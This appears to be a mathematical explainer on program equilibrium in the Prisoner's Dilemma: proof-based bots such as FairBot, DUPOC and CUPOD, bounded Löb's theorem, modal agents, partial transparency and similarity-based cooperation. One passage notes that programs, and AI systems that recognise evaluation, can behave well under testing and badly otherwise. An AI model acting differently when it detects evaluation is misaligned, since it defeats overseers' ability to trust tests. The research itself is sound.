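CUPOD seems the more cooperative of the two designs, and one would expect two copies of it to cooperate with each other because, as with two FairBots, each copy's search for a proof seems to lead into an endless regress and so to fail. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the corresponding question about two DUPOCs, and about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof.

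Löb's theorem shows that it doesn't. Let φ be the sentence "CUPOD(k) defects against a copy of itself".

1. Suppose φ has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. CUPOD(k) searches all proofs of that length, so it finds this one and defects.
3. This establishes □ₖφ → φ, and the proof system can establish it too, by reading the code.
4. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then says that, once k is large enough, φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

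Both copies find the proof, and both defect. Two FairBots cooperate for the same reason, with C in place of D.

With k = 10, by contrast, no proof fits within the budget, so two CUPODs cooperate. The increase in budget that protects CUPOD from DefectBot therefore also makes it defect against its own copies. Critch and colleagues conclude that a human institution about to reveal its inner workings should first switch from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

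### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), soundness excludes only the outcome (C, D). The outcome is (C, C) if DUPOC proves that CUPOD cooperates, which means proving that CUPOD's search fails. It is (D, D) if CUPOD proves that DUPOC's search fails. If both searches fail, each program falls back on its default and the outcome is (D, C).

With no limit on proof length, both searches fail and the outcome is (D, C). Either search could succeed only if PA proved that some sentence has no proof in PA. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

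This reasoning doesn't carry over to a limited search. PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols by checking all the candidates, but it is hard to tell whether a proof of this fact could itself fit into k symbols. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is still (D, C) for large k, but left the problem open. They considered arguing that DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images and so ought to play opposite actions, which would leave only (D, C) because (C, D) is impossible. But they noted that C and D trade places only in the two programs, not inside the proof checker. A proof about cooperation might be a little shorter than the matching proof about defection, so one search could succeed where its mirror image fails.

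Duclaux and colleagues repair the argument by constructing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. They call swapping the two constants "transposition".

1. Exchange the two constants in every line of a proof. The axioms of PA don't mention them and stay as they were, and the rules of logic treat all constants alike. The added axiom becomes its own mirror image, which the system also includes as an axiom. The result is a proof of the transposed sentence with exactly as many symbols as before.
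2. Exchange C and D throughout the code of DUPOC(k), including the sentence that it tries to prove. This produces CUPOD(k), and the same exchange turns CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k).
3. By step 1, a search succeeds exactly when the transposed search succeeds with the same budget. So transposing both programs in a match reverses both of their actions.
4. Suppose DUPOC(k) plays a against CUPOD(k), which plays b. Transposing both programs puts CUPOD(k) in the first seat and DUPOC(k) in the second, and by step 3 CUPOD(k) now plays the opposite of a. But this is the same match with the seats exchanged, so CUPOD(k) still plays b. Hence b is the opposite of a.
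5. The outcome is therefore (C, D) or (D, C), and soundness excludes (C, D).

Step 3 depends on how a sentence refers to a program. Duclaux and colleagues name each program with an expression that contains the constants, so exchanging the constants turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k). If the sentence used a plain code number for DUPOC(k), the exchange would not change that number, and the transposed sentence would still be about DUPOC(k).

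None of these steps estimates the length of a proof, so the outcome is (D, C) whenever both programs have the same budget. DUPOC(k) gets 3 and CUPOD(k) gets −1. Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, has checked the proof.

The theorem applies to one particular proof system. Critch and colleagues posed the problem for any extension of PA that meets a few efficiency conditions, and that general problem remains open. In a system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof and its mirror image could differ in length by a few symbols, which would make step 1 fail.

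The table gives the outcomes for a budget too small for any relevant proof and for a large one.

| Match | No proof fits | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) against CooperateBot | (D, C) | (C, C) |
| DUPOC(k) against DefectBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| DUPOC(k) against its copy | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CUPOD(k) against CooperateBot | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| CUPOD(k) against DefectBot | (C, D) | (D, D) |
| CUPOD(k) against its copy | (C, C) | (D, D) |
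| DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) | (D, C) | (D, C) |

### A valid proof about the wrong match

A program can demand proof, use a sound system and still be exploited. Barasz and colleagues give the example of JustBot.

```
JustBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot and JustBot both look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent. But only FairBot's test is about the match it is playing, since JustBot tests how its opponent plays against FairBot.

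The program that exploits JustBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to FairBot's, and defects otherwise.

1. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, since comparing two texts is a finite computation.
2. JustBot finds the proof and cooperates.
3. The exploiter compares JustBot's source code with FairBot's, finds that they differ, and defects.

The outcome is (C, D) every time. The same program cooperates with FairBot itself, and both get 2. JustBot's proof is true, but it doesn't establish what the opponent will do to JustBot. TitForTatBot loses to OBot because of the same mistake.

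The exploiter succeeds by reading its opponent's text. Barasz and colleagues prove that no "modal agent" can exploit JustBot. Modal agents are programs, such as FairBot, whose moves depend only on what is provable about how the opponent plays against them and against certain simpler programs. Since JustBot and FairBot play identically, a modal agent must make the same move against both.

Barasz and colleagues don't expect a program like JustBot to arise naturally, but a careless programmer could produce one. For example, someone might write FairBot with its own code stored as a fixed quotation, then edit the rest of the program and forget to update the quotation. The new program would look for proofs about how opponents treat the old version, and anyone who still has the old version's code could exploit it.

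### Reading the opponent imperfectly

So far every program has read its opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent, meaning a probability for each program the other player may have submitted. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each submitted program gives rise to.

TauDupocBot is a version of DUPOC for this setting. It looks for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate with it, then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution. With α = 0.8, it cooperates when at least 80% of the probability lies on programs it has proved cooperative.

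TauDupocBot is exploitable even though its proof system is sound. Suppose a player submits DefectBot, and the resulting belief puts 90% on CooperateBot and 10% on DefectBot. TauDupocBot proves that CooperateBot would cooperate, reaches a total of 0.9 and cooperates with DefectBot. The proof is correct, but it doesn't protect TauDupocBot because it is about CooperateBot and the player submitted DefectBot.

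TauDupocBot can go wrong even when its belief about the opponent's program is correct. Its proofs concern what the opponent does when it is certain it is facing TauDupocBot. In the game, the opponent has only a belief about which program it faces, so it may act differently.

The damage from this depends on what players can hide. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

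The proof is that in any such equilibrium, either player could switch to an indistinguishable program that plays a best reply to the opponent's action. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would take the same action. The switch can't be profitable at an equilibrium, so both players must already be playing best replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player in a pair of cooperators could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to a defector that looks the same, so mutual defection is the only possible outcome of such an equilibrium.

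Some players can't read the opponent's program and can only test it on a set of inputs. The program can then behave well on those inputs and badly on the rest. Testing deters this only if the program can't tell a test from the real game, and the same condition protects ε-grounded FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues note that the same worry arises with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

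Cooperation may survive under partial transparency. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with the standard payoffs and eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and EBot, which runs its opponent against several simple programs before choosing. They adapted each program to take a belief as its input and to cooperate when its total reached the caution level α.

They generated the beliefs by giving more probability to programs that resemble the one actually submitted, and measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure is how many of the eight opponents the two programs act differently against. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

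The transparency level t puts both measures on a common scale. It is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average:

t = 1 − (uncertainty remaining) / (uncertainty at the start).

The formula measures uncertainty in bits, so eight equally likely programs give 3 bits. At t = 0 the signal reveals nothing about the opponent, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. At t = 0.48 about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty of three equally likely programs.

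For each caution level they then found the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which some equilibrium has both players always cooperating:

| Caution α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With caution 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, and full cooperation first appears at t = 0.48. Both outcomes remain possible at every higher t. More cautious programs need a clearer view of each other to cooperate.

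The last row follows from how the beliefs are built. Unless transparency is full, every belief gives some probability to each of the eight programs, including DefectBot. A version of DUPOC with caution 1 can never prove that DefectBot cooperates, so its total stays below 1 and it always defects. Beliefs that gave some programs zero probability might allow cooperation at a lower level of transparency.

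The other thresholds depend on Duclaux and colleagues' unproved assumption that DUPOC's searches fail against DBot and EBot. If the searches succeed, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

The equilibria are also weaker than those of the open-source game, because a player here can switch only to another of the eight programs rather than to any program. None of the eight was written to exploit the gaps in a particular transparency map.

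## Why can cooperation fail between programs that behave the same?

A sound proof system keeps FairBot from cooperating with a defector, but it doesn't ensure that FairBot cooperates with every cooperator. Conditional cooperators often defect against programs that would have cooperated, sometimes because of a difference that doesn't affect what either program does.

### One added comment

CliqueBot is the clearest case, since two versions of it defect against each other even if they differ only by Howard's extra spaces. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of an added comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. When CliqueBot meets the commented version, CliqueBot′, each player gets 0, whereas two exact copies would get 2 each.

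A CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python defect against each other for the same reason. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because of this. Cooper and colleagues expect such mismatches when people from different communities write their own versions.

Either player could fix the mismatch by submitting a copy of the other's program, so CliqueBot against CliqueBot′ is not a program equilibrium. But the players must choose programs without knowing which version the other will pick. If each player independently picks one of ten equally popular versions, they match one time in ten and earn 0.2 on average.

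Strictly speaking, CliqueBot and CliqueBot′ follow the same rule but don't behave identically, because each one recognises a different text. A program that really does behave like CliqueBot has to look for CliqueBot's text instead of its own:

```
CliqueTwin(opponent):
    if opponent's source code = CliqueBot's source code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CliqueTwin makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, but it does even worse than CliqueBot′. When the two play each other, CliqueTwin cooperates because it recognises CliqueBot's text, while CliqueBot defects because CliqueTwin's text differs from its own. The outcome (CliqueBot, CliqueTwin) is (D, C), and CliqueTwin gets −1.

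### A list of approved programs

An obvious repair is to give the program a list of source codes and have it cooperate with any opponent on the list. Barasz and colleagues think this is only a partial fix, and the problem does return when players edit their lists.

If the player with CliqueBot′ adds CliqueBot to its list, the new program cooperates with CliqueBot. CliqueBot still defects, so the player's payoff falls from 0 to −1. A list is safe only if every program on it cooperates in return. Adding an entry also changes the program's own source code, so any program that had the old version on its list will no longer recognise the new one. The players would have to agree on all their lists before the game, and players who can do that could instead agree to submit the same program.

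The list could contain patterns instead of complete texts. A program might ignore comments and spacing, which would let CliqueBot and CliqueBot′ cooperate if both used the same pattern. Patterns can handle the differences that the programmer thought of, but not every difference, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Barasz and colleagues also object that somebody has to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and the program itself does none of that reasoning.

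### Programs that respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues' remedy is the modal agent, whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves. Each modal agent X has a formula φ built from letters, "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and the symbol □, which means "it is provable that". The letter p stands for "the opponent cooperates with X", and each letter qᵢ stands for "the opponent cooperates with Yᵢ", where Yᵢ is a simpler modal agent. Every letter must appear inside a □, so X's move can depend on whether a statement is provable, but not directly on whether it is true. X cooperates exactly when φ holds, and PA must be able to prove this for each opponent.

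FairBot's formula is □p. CooperateBot's formula is simply "true" and DefectBot's is "false".

Barasz and colleagues call two programs Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent W, PA proves that Y cooperates with W if and only if Z does. They then prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent programs. For FairBot the argument goes like this:

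1. Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, so PA proves "Y cooperates with FairBot if and only if Z cooperates with FairBot".
2. Suppose FairBot cooperates with Y. Then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof that Z cooperates with FairBot.
4. FairBot therefore cooperates with Z as well. The same argument works with Y and Z exchanged.

For other modal agents, the same substitution works inside every □ in the formula. CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself but defects against CliqueTwin, even though PA can easily prove that CliqueBot and CliqueTwin are equivalent, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues also show that when two modal agents meet, the outcome depends only on their formulas. Two programmers working independently can each write a program with the formula □p, and the programs will cooperate.

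A modal agent treats equivalent programs alike, but it may still defect against them. With no limit on proof length, CUPOD is a modal agent with the formula ¬□¬p ("there is no proof that the opponent defects"), and it defects against its own copy.

### Equivalent in fact, but not provably

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent, by definition, only if there is a proof in PA that they make the same moves. The following agent shows that two programs can make the same moves without such a proof.

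```
ConsistencyBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic is consistent:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

This is AbsurdBot with its moves reversed. PA is consistent, or at least everything in this subject assumes so, and ConsistencyBot therefore cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. FairBot nevertheless cooperates only with CooperateBot:

1. To cooperate with ConsistencyBot, FairBot needs a proof in PA that ConsistencyBot cooperates. PA can read ConsistencyBot's code, so such a proof would also give a proof that PA is consistent.
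2. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine derives as a special case of Löb's theorem, PA has no such proof if it is consistent.
3. FairBot finds no proof and defects. The outcome (FairBot, ConsistencyBot) is (D, C), so FairBot gets 3 and ConsistencyBot gets −1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about modal agents, because ConsistencyBot and CooperateBot are not behaviourally equivalent in the required sense. FairBot's proof system isn't at fault either, since it has proved nothing false. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 would cooperate with ConsistencyBot, because PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. But this FairBot would defect against an agent that cooperates if and only if PA+1 is consistent.

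ConsistencyBot, like FairBot, is an idealisation that can't actually be run, since no finite search can confirm that PA never leads to a contradiction. A program that can be run might instead search for a contradiction only among proofs no longer than its opponent's source code, and cooperate if it finds none. This program always halts and always cooperates. PA can't prove that it cooperates with every opponent, because opponents can be arbitrarily long, and proving this would again amount to proving that PA is consistent. But for any one opponent, PA can reproduce the finite search and prove that the program cooperates. Behavioural equivalence requires only these separate proofs, so the program is behaviourally equivalent to CooperateBot, and FairBot cooperates with it.

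The same holds for any two programs that halt against every opponent and always make the same move. Two programs can be equivalent without being provably equivalent only when a move depends on an infinite search. For programs with a proof budget, the proof exists but may be too long for the budget, as may happen when DUPOC(k) faces a program that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot.

A program that simulates its opponent doesn't need to prove that the two are equivalent, but the opponent must halt. A program that searches without limit for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would never do so.

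### Cooperators of different designs

Players who don't coordinate may well submit programs that differ in more than their wording. Some combinations work surprisingly well.

FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. Critch and colleagues emphasise this as an advantage over Tennenholtz's approach, which relied on a language made up for the purpose. FairBots can also use different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both systems include a common system to which Löb's theorem applies, and that the common system can prove that they include it.

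This explains why FairBot₁, which uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, can cooperate with FairBot₂, which uses PA+1, although their proof systems contradict each other. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. If PA proves B, then FairBot₁'s system also proves B, because it contains all the axioms of PA. FairBot₁ then cooperates. In symbols, □B → A.
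2. In the same way, □A → B.
3. PA can prove both of these statements, since it can check that each system's axioms include its own. They are the same two statements that start the proof for two ordinary FairBots, so PA proves A and B by Löb's theorem.
4. Both systems contain these proofs, so both FairBots cooperate.

The axioms the two systems disagree on are never used. But the cooperation is not a program equilibrium, because the player with FairBot₂ could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to AbsurdBot.

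Oesterheld proves that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, even though FairBot relies on proof and ε-grounded FairBot relies on simulation.

1. If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot. On heads it cooperates outright, and on tails it copies FairBot's C.
3. PA can prove both of these steps from the code, so it proves □φ → φ.
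4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

ε-grounded FairBot behaves enough like a copy of its opponent for the usual argument to go through. Its coin causes little trouble. Oesterheld treats the random numbers as an extra input, an endless string of zeros and ones. With ε = 1/32, for example, the program cooperates outright if the first five digits are all 0 and otherwise simulates. Step 2 only has to consider these two cases, so PA doesn't need a theory of probability.

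The match against ε-grounded FairBot is even simpler for CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program from Critch and colleagues. CIMCIC looks for a proof of the weaker sentence "if CIMCIC cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". That sentence follows directly from the code, as in step 2, without Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. For ε = 0.05, any θ up to 0.95 leads to mutual cooperation. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects and gets an average payoff of 0.15, while ε-grounded FairBot gets −0.05.

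Oesterheld concludes that any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the adjusted PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of them. Critch has a similar result for a class of programs with limited proof searches. Each program in this class cooperates whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that its opponent will cooperate with it, and any two of them cooperate with each other if their search budgets are large enough.

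### A true condition that blocks cooperation

All of these proofs need PA to establish that a proof of one program's cooperation would lead the other to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues construct a family of programs, WaitFairBot, for which PA can't establish this.

```
WaitFairBot_K(opponent):
    if PA+K is consistent
       and PA+K proves "opponent(WaitFairBot_K) = C":
        return C
    else:
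        return D
```

Here PA+K is the Kth system in the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on. If all these systems are sound, the first condition is always true, so it looks redundant. Without it, the program would be a FairBot that uses PA+K and would cooperate with the ordinary FairBot because both proof systems include PA.

With the condition in place, the two programs defect against each other:

1. WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K is consistent, and PA can prove this from the code.
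2. If PA also proved that WaitFairBot cooperates with FairBot, it would prove that PA+K is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, PA has no such proof. FairBot's search fails and FairBot defects.
4. PA+K is sound, so it can't prove the false sentence that FairBot cooperates. WaitFairBot defects as well.

Two copies of WaitFairBot also fail to cooperate with each other. Each would need a proof in PA+K that the other cooperates, which would yield a proof in PA+K that PA+K is consistent. WaitFairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, whose cooperation doesn't depend on proving anything.

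For any given K, a FairBot that uses the stronger proof system PA+(K+1) can reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, because it has the consistency of PA+K as an axiom. But it and WaitFairBot_(K+1) don't reach mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has this problem with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

The published proof is only an outline, but the idea is fairly clear. A modal agent's formula is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. None of the systems up to PA+K can rule out that PA+K is inconsistent, in which case WaitFairBot_K would always defect. If K is high enough, the agent therefore can't distinguish WaitFairBot_K from DefectBot, and it defects against both. Every modal agent of this kind fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K for some K, though no single K is high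 enough for all of them.

### Measuring similarity instead of matching text

CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by one comment, just as it defects against DefectBot. A more forgiving program could cooperate with opponents that are similar enough to itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that don't see their opponent's code and instead receive a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the players might infer it from their programs' shared code base.

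In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus some noise, which is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Their payoffs are the standard ones with 1 added to each, which doesn't affect the players' choices. With the standard payoffs, some pairs of thresholds give these results:

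| Thresholds of players 1 and 2 | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 2, 2 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 1.5, 1.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1, 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 1.25, 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 100% | 3, −1 |

Two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 lowers their threshold by a small amount d. The gap grows by d and the threshold shrinks by d, so player 2's cooperation rate falls by 2d, which gains them 2d points. Only the wider gap affects player 1, whose cooperation rate falls by d. Player 2 loses 3d points as a result, for a net loss of d. Raising the threshold is worse, because player 2 gains nothing and still loses 3d.

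Unlike with CliqueBot, a small mismatch does only a little damage. With thresholds of 1 and 0.9, the players still earn 1.5 and 1.9, while two slightly different CliqueBots would earn nothing. The players still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both players always defect.

A program that bases its choice only on similarity can defect against an opponent for being more cooperative than itself, as the last row of the table shows. Player 2's threshold of 2 makes their program more willing to cooperate, and it cooperates every time. But player 1 always defects because player 2's program is so different from their own. FairBot would instead check whether the opponent is going to cooperate.

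Cooperation also depends on the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, and a player who cooperates still loses 1 point but gives the other player 2 instead of 3, then neither player cooperates more than half the time in any equilibrium of these threshold programs.

In principle, a measure of difference can support the same equilibrium outcomes as full access to the code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, for any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. However, the measure in their proof is 0 when the players submit exactly the prescribed pair of programs and 1 otherwise. It checks for an exact match, as CliqueBot does, so it is just as brittle.

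More natural measures of how much two programs differ can spare the players from choosing among lopsided agreements, which reading the code doesn't do. Suppose the measure treats the players symmetrically, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information about programs that are very different. Then in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

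Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the networks can cooperate to varying degrees, with payoffs of −1 each for full cooperation and −5 each for full defection. They measured the difference between the two networks as the average distance between their outputs, plus noise. When the networks took turns adapting to each other, none of the 26 runs led to cooperation, and the average payoff was about −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

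The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but then cooperated less as they adapted to each other. The researchers warn that learning to tell a copy from a random network may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to defect, so it may cooperate with opponents that are too different from itself.

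## What changes when proofs must be short?

A computer can't finish FairBot's unlimited proof search when no proof exists, so a program that has to act needs a proof budget, such as DUPOC(k)'s limit of k symbols. A true sentence then helps the program only if the sentence has a proof that fits the budget. Some results about FairBot still hold with a budget once k is large, while others then depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

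### Löb's theorem with a budget

Löb's theorem fails if □ is simply replaced by □ₖ, because PA can prove □ₖφ → φ without proving φ. For example, let φ be "0 = 1" and let k be 10. PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, but it can go through every string of up to 10 symbols and prove that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. An "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so PA proves □₁₀φ → φ.

Critch avoids this problem by treating all budgets at once. His theorem, which he circulated in 2016 and published in 2019, concerns a statement p[k] that mentions a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". In the simplest case it reads:

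**If PA proves "for every k, □ₖp[k] → p[k]", then there is a threshold K such that PA proves "for every k > K, p[k]".**

The counterexample no longer works because PA would need a single proof that 0 = 1 has no proof of any length, and PA would then prove its own consistency.

Critch measures proofs in symbols rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. He also writes numbers in binary. Traditional PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so a number k takes about k symbols. In binary it takes about log₂ k, and the theorem depends on this saving.

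The proof follows that of the ordinary theorem, with a running count of symbols. Let ψ[k] be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p[k]".

1. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols. By the equivalence, "if ψ[k] has such a proof, then p[k]" has a proof that is longer only by some multiple of log k.
2. "ψ[k] has such a proof" also has a proof, which checks the short one line by line. Critch and colleagues assume that this takes at most a fixed multiple of the original length, say c√k symbols.
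3. Joining the two gives a proof of p[k] with about (c + 1)√k symbols, plus a multiple of log k. For large k the total is less than k, so □ₖp[k] holds, and p[k] follows by the theorem's hypothesis.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 for all large k together. The conclusion is that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p[k], which is just ψ[k] again. PA therefore has one proof, of some fixed length, that ψ[k] holds for every large k.
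5. Applying this general proof to a particular k means writing k into it, which adds only a multiple of log k. For large k the result is shorter than √k symbols. So ψ[k] does have a proof of at most √k symbols, and p[k] follows.

Any function that grows faster than log k and slower than k would do in place of √k.

### Two DUPOCs and an unknown threshold

Let p[k] be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. As with two CUPODs, PA can prove from the code that if p[k] has a proof within the budget, then p[k] is true, so the bounded theorem applies. For every k above some threshold K, both copies find a proof and the outcome is (C, C).

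Nobody has computed the threshold K. The theorem shows only that K exists, and the outcome may be different below it, just as two CUPODs cooperate when k = 10 but defect when k is large. Thresholds like this are common. Duclaux and colleagues separate outcomes that hold at every budget, because soundness alone settles them, from those that hold for all sufficiently large k. The outcome of DUPOC(k) against DefectBot is in the first group, but even the outcome against CooperateBot is in the second. They show that a single general proof covers CooperateBot's cooperation with DUPOC(k) for every k. They infer that this proof exists from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of any sentence that holds in every structure satisfying the axioms. The completeness theorem doesn't give the proof's length, so the budget at which DUPOC(k) starts to cooperate with CooperateBot is unknown.

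The best general bounds don't help much either. For their own proof system, Duclaux and colleagues replace the assumption in step 2 with a weaker statement that they prove, which is that the length of the checking proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original. Doubling the original can therefore multiply the bound by about 65,000. The argument still works, with a power of log k in place of √k, but k has to be larger than (log₂ k)¹⁶. Even ignoring everything else that adds to proof length, a useful budget would have to be at least about 3 × 10³² symbols. The shortest proof that two DUPOCs cooperate may be far shorter than this argument can guarantee. Critch and colleagues list tracking these lengths as an open problem and would like software that reports the budget each search needs.

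### Different code and different budgets

Players who write their programs independently will probably choose different budgets, and this can prevent cooperation. Suppose DUPOC(1,000) meets a DUPOC whose budget is a number with 2,000 binary digits. If a proof must be at least as long as the sentence it proves, and naming a program means writing out its budget in binary, DUPOC(1,000) can't prove anything about this opponent. It therefore defects, even though the opponent differs only in having a much larger budget.

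Critch's solution is to allow a program longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code, and let G be an increasing function that sets the extra proof length. A program Aₖ is *G-fair* if PA proves that Aₖ cooperates with the opponent whenever "the opponent cooperates with Aₖ" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols.

His cooperation criterion is that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough. For any G-fair A and B, there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r. If checking a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough. An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code would then add 7 million symbols to the budget.

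The proof applies the bounded theorem to the statement p[k], "Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than k".

1. Suppose p[k] has a short proof. Writing in particular values of m and n adds only multiples of log m and log n.
2. Bₙ's code contains the number n, so it has at least log₂ n symbols. Aₘ's allowance grows with the length of that code, so it covers the cost of mentioning n, even if n is vastly larger than m. Bₙ's allowance covers m in the same way.
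3. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates because it is G-fair.
4. So a short proof of p[k] would make p[k] true. By the bounded theorem, p[k] holds for all large k.

The two programs can have different code, since the proof uses only their G-fairness. But the threshold r depends on the pair, and the theorem doesn't provide one budget large enough for every G-fair partner. G-fairness also doesn't protect a program from exploitation, since even CooperateBot is G-fair because it cooperates whether or not the proof exists.

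### Proving that a search failed

Critch's criterion covers programs that cooperate because they find a proof. Other programs, such as CUPOD, cooperate because they look for a proof and don't find one, and their cooperation is much harder to verify.

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but a failed search produces no such proof. PA can prove that the search failed by checking every candidate, though writing this out takes far more than k symbols. This does not settle whether a shorter proof of the failure exists.

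Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a failed search can't always have a short certificate. AntiBot looks for a proof of what it is about to do and then does the opposite.

```
AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "AntiBot(k)(opponent) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against a copy of itself".

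1. Suppose φ has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is false. A sound system can't prove a false sentence, so φ has no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails and it defects. This makes φ true.
3. Now suppose that whenever a search of k symbols fails, some proof of at most k symbols shows what the program does as a result. For AntiBot, this would be a proof that it defects, which is a proof of φ. Step 1 has ruled that out.

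So φ is true, but every proof of it has more than k symbols. DUPOC cooperates if there is a short proof that it cooperates, whereas AntiBot would cooperate if there were a short proof that it defects, so no short proof of AntiBot's defection can exist. The argument doesn't show whether the shortest proof exceeds k by one symbol or by a great many.

### A cooperator that DUPOC may not recognise

AntiBot is contrived, but DUPOC has the same difficulty with programs that do cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues' main example is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CUPOD(k).

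```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent = CUPOD(k)":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The equals sign here means that the two programs have identical code. Against DUPOC(k), the match goes as follows.

1. CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). This is false, so by soundness the search fails at every budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates.
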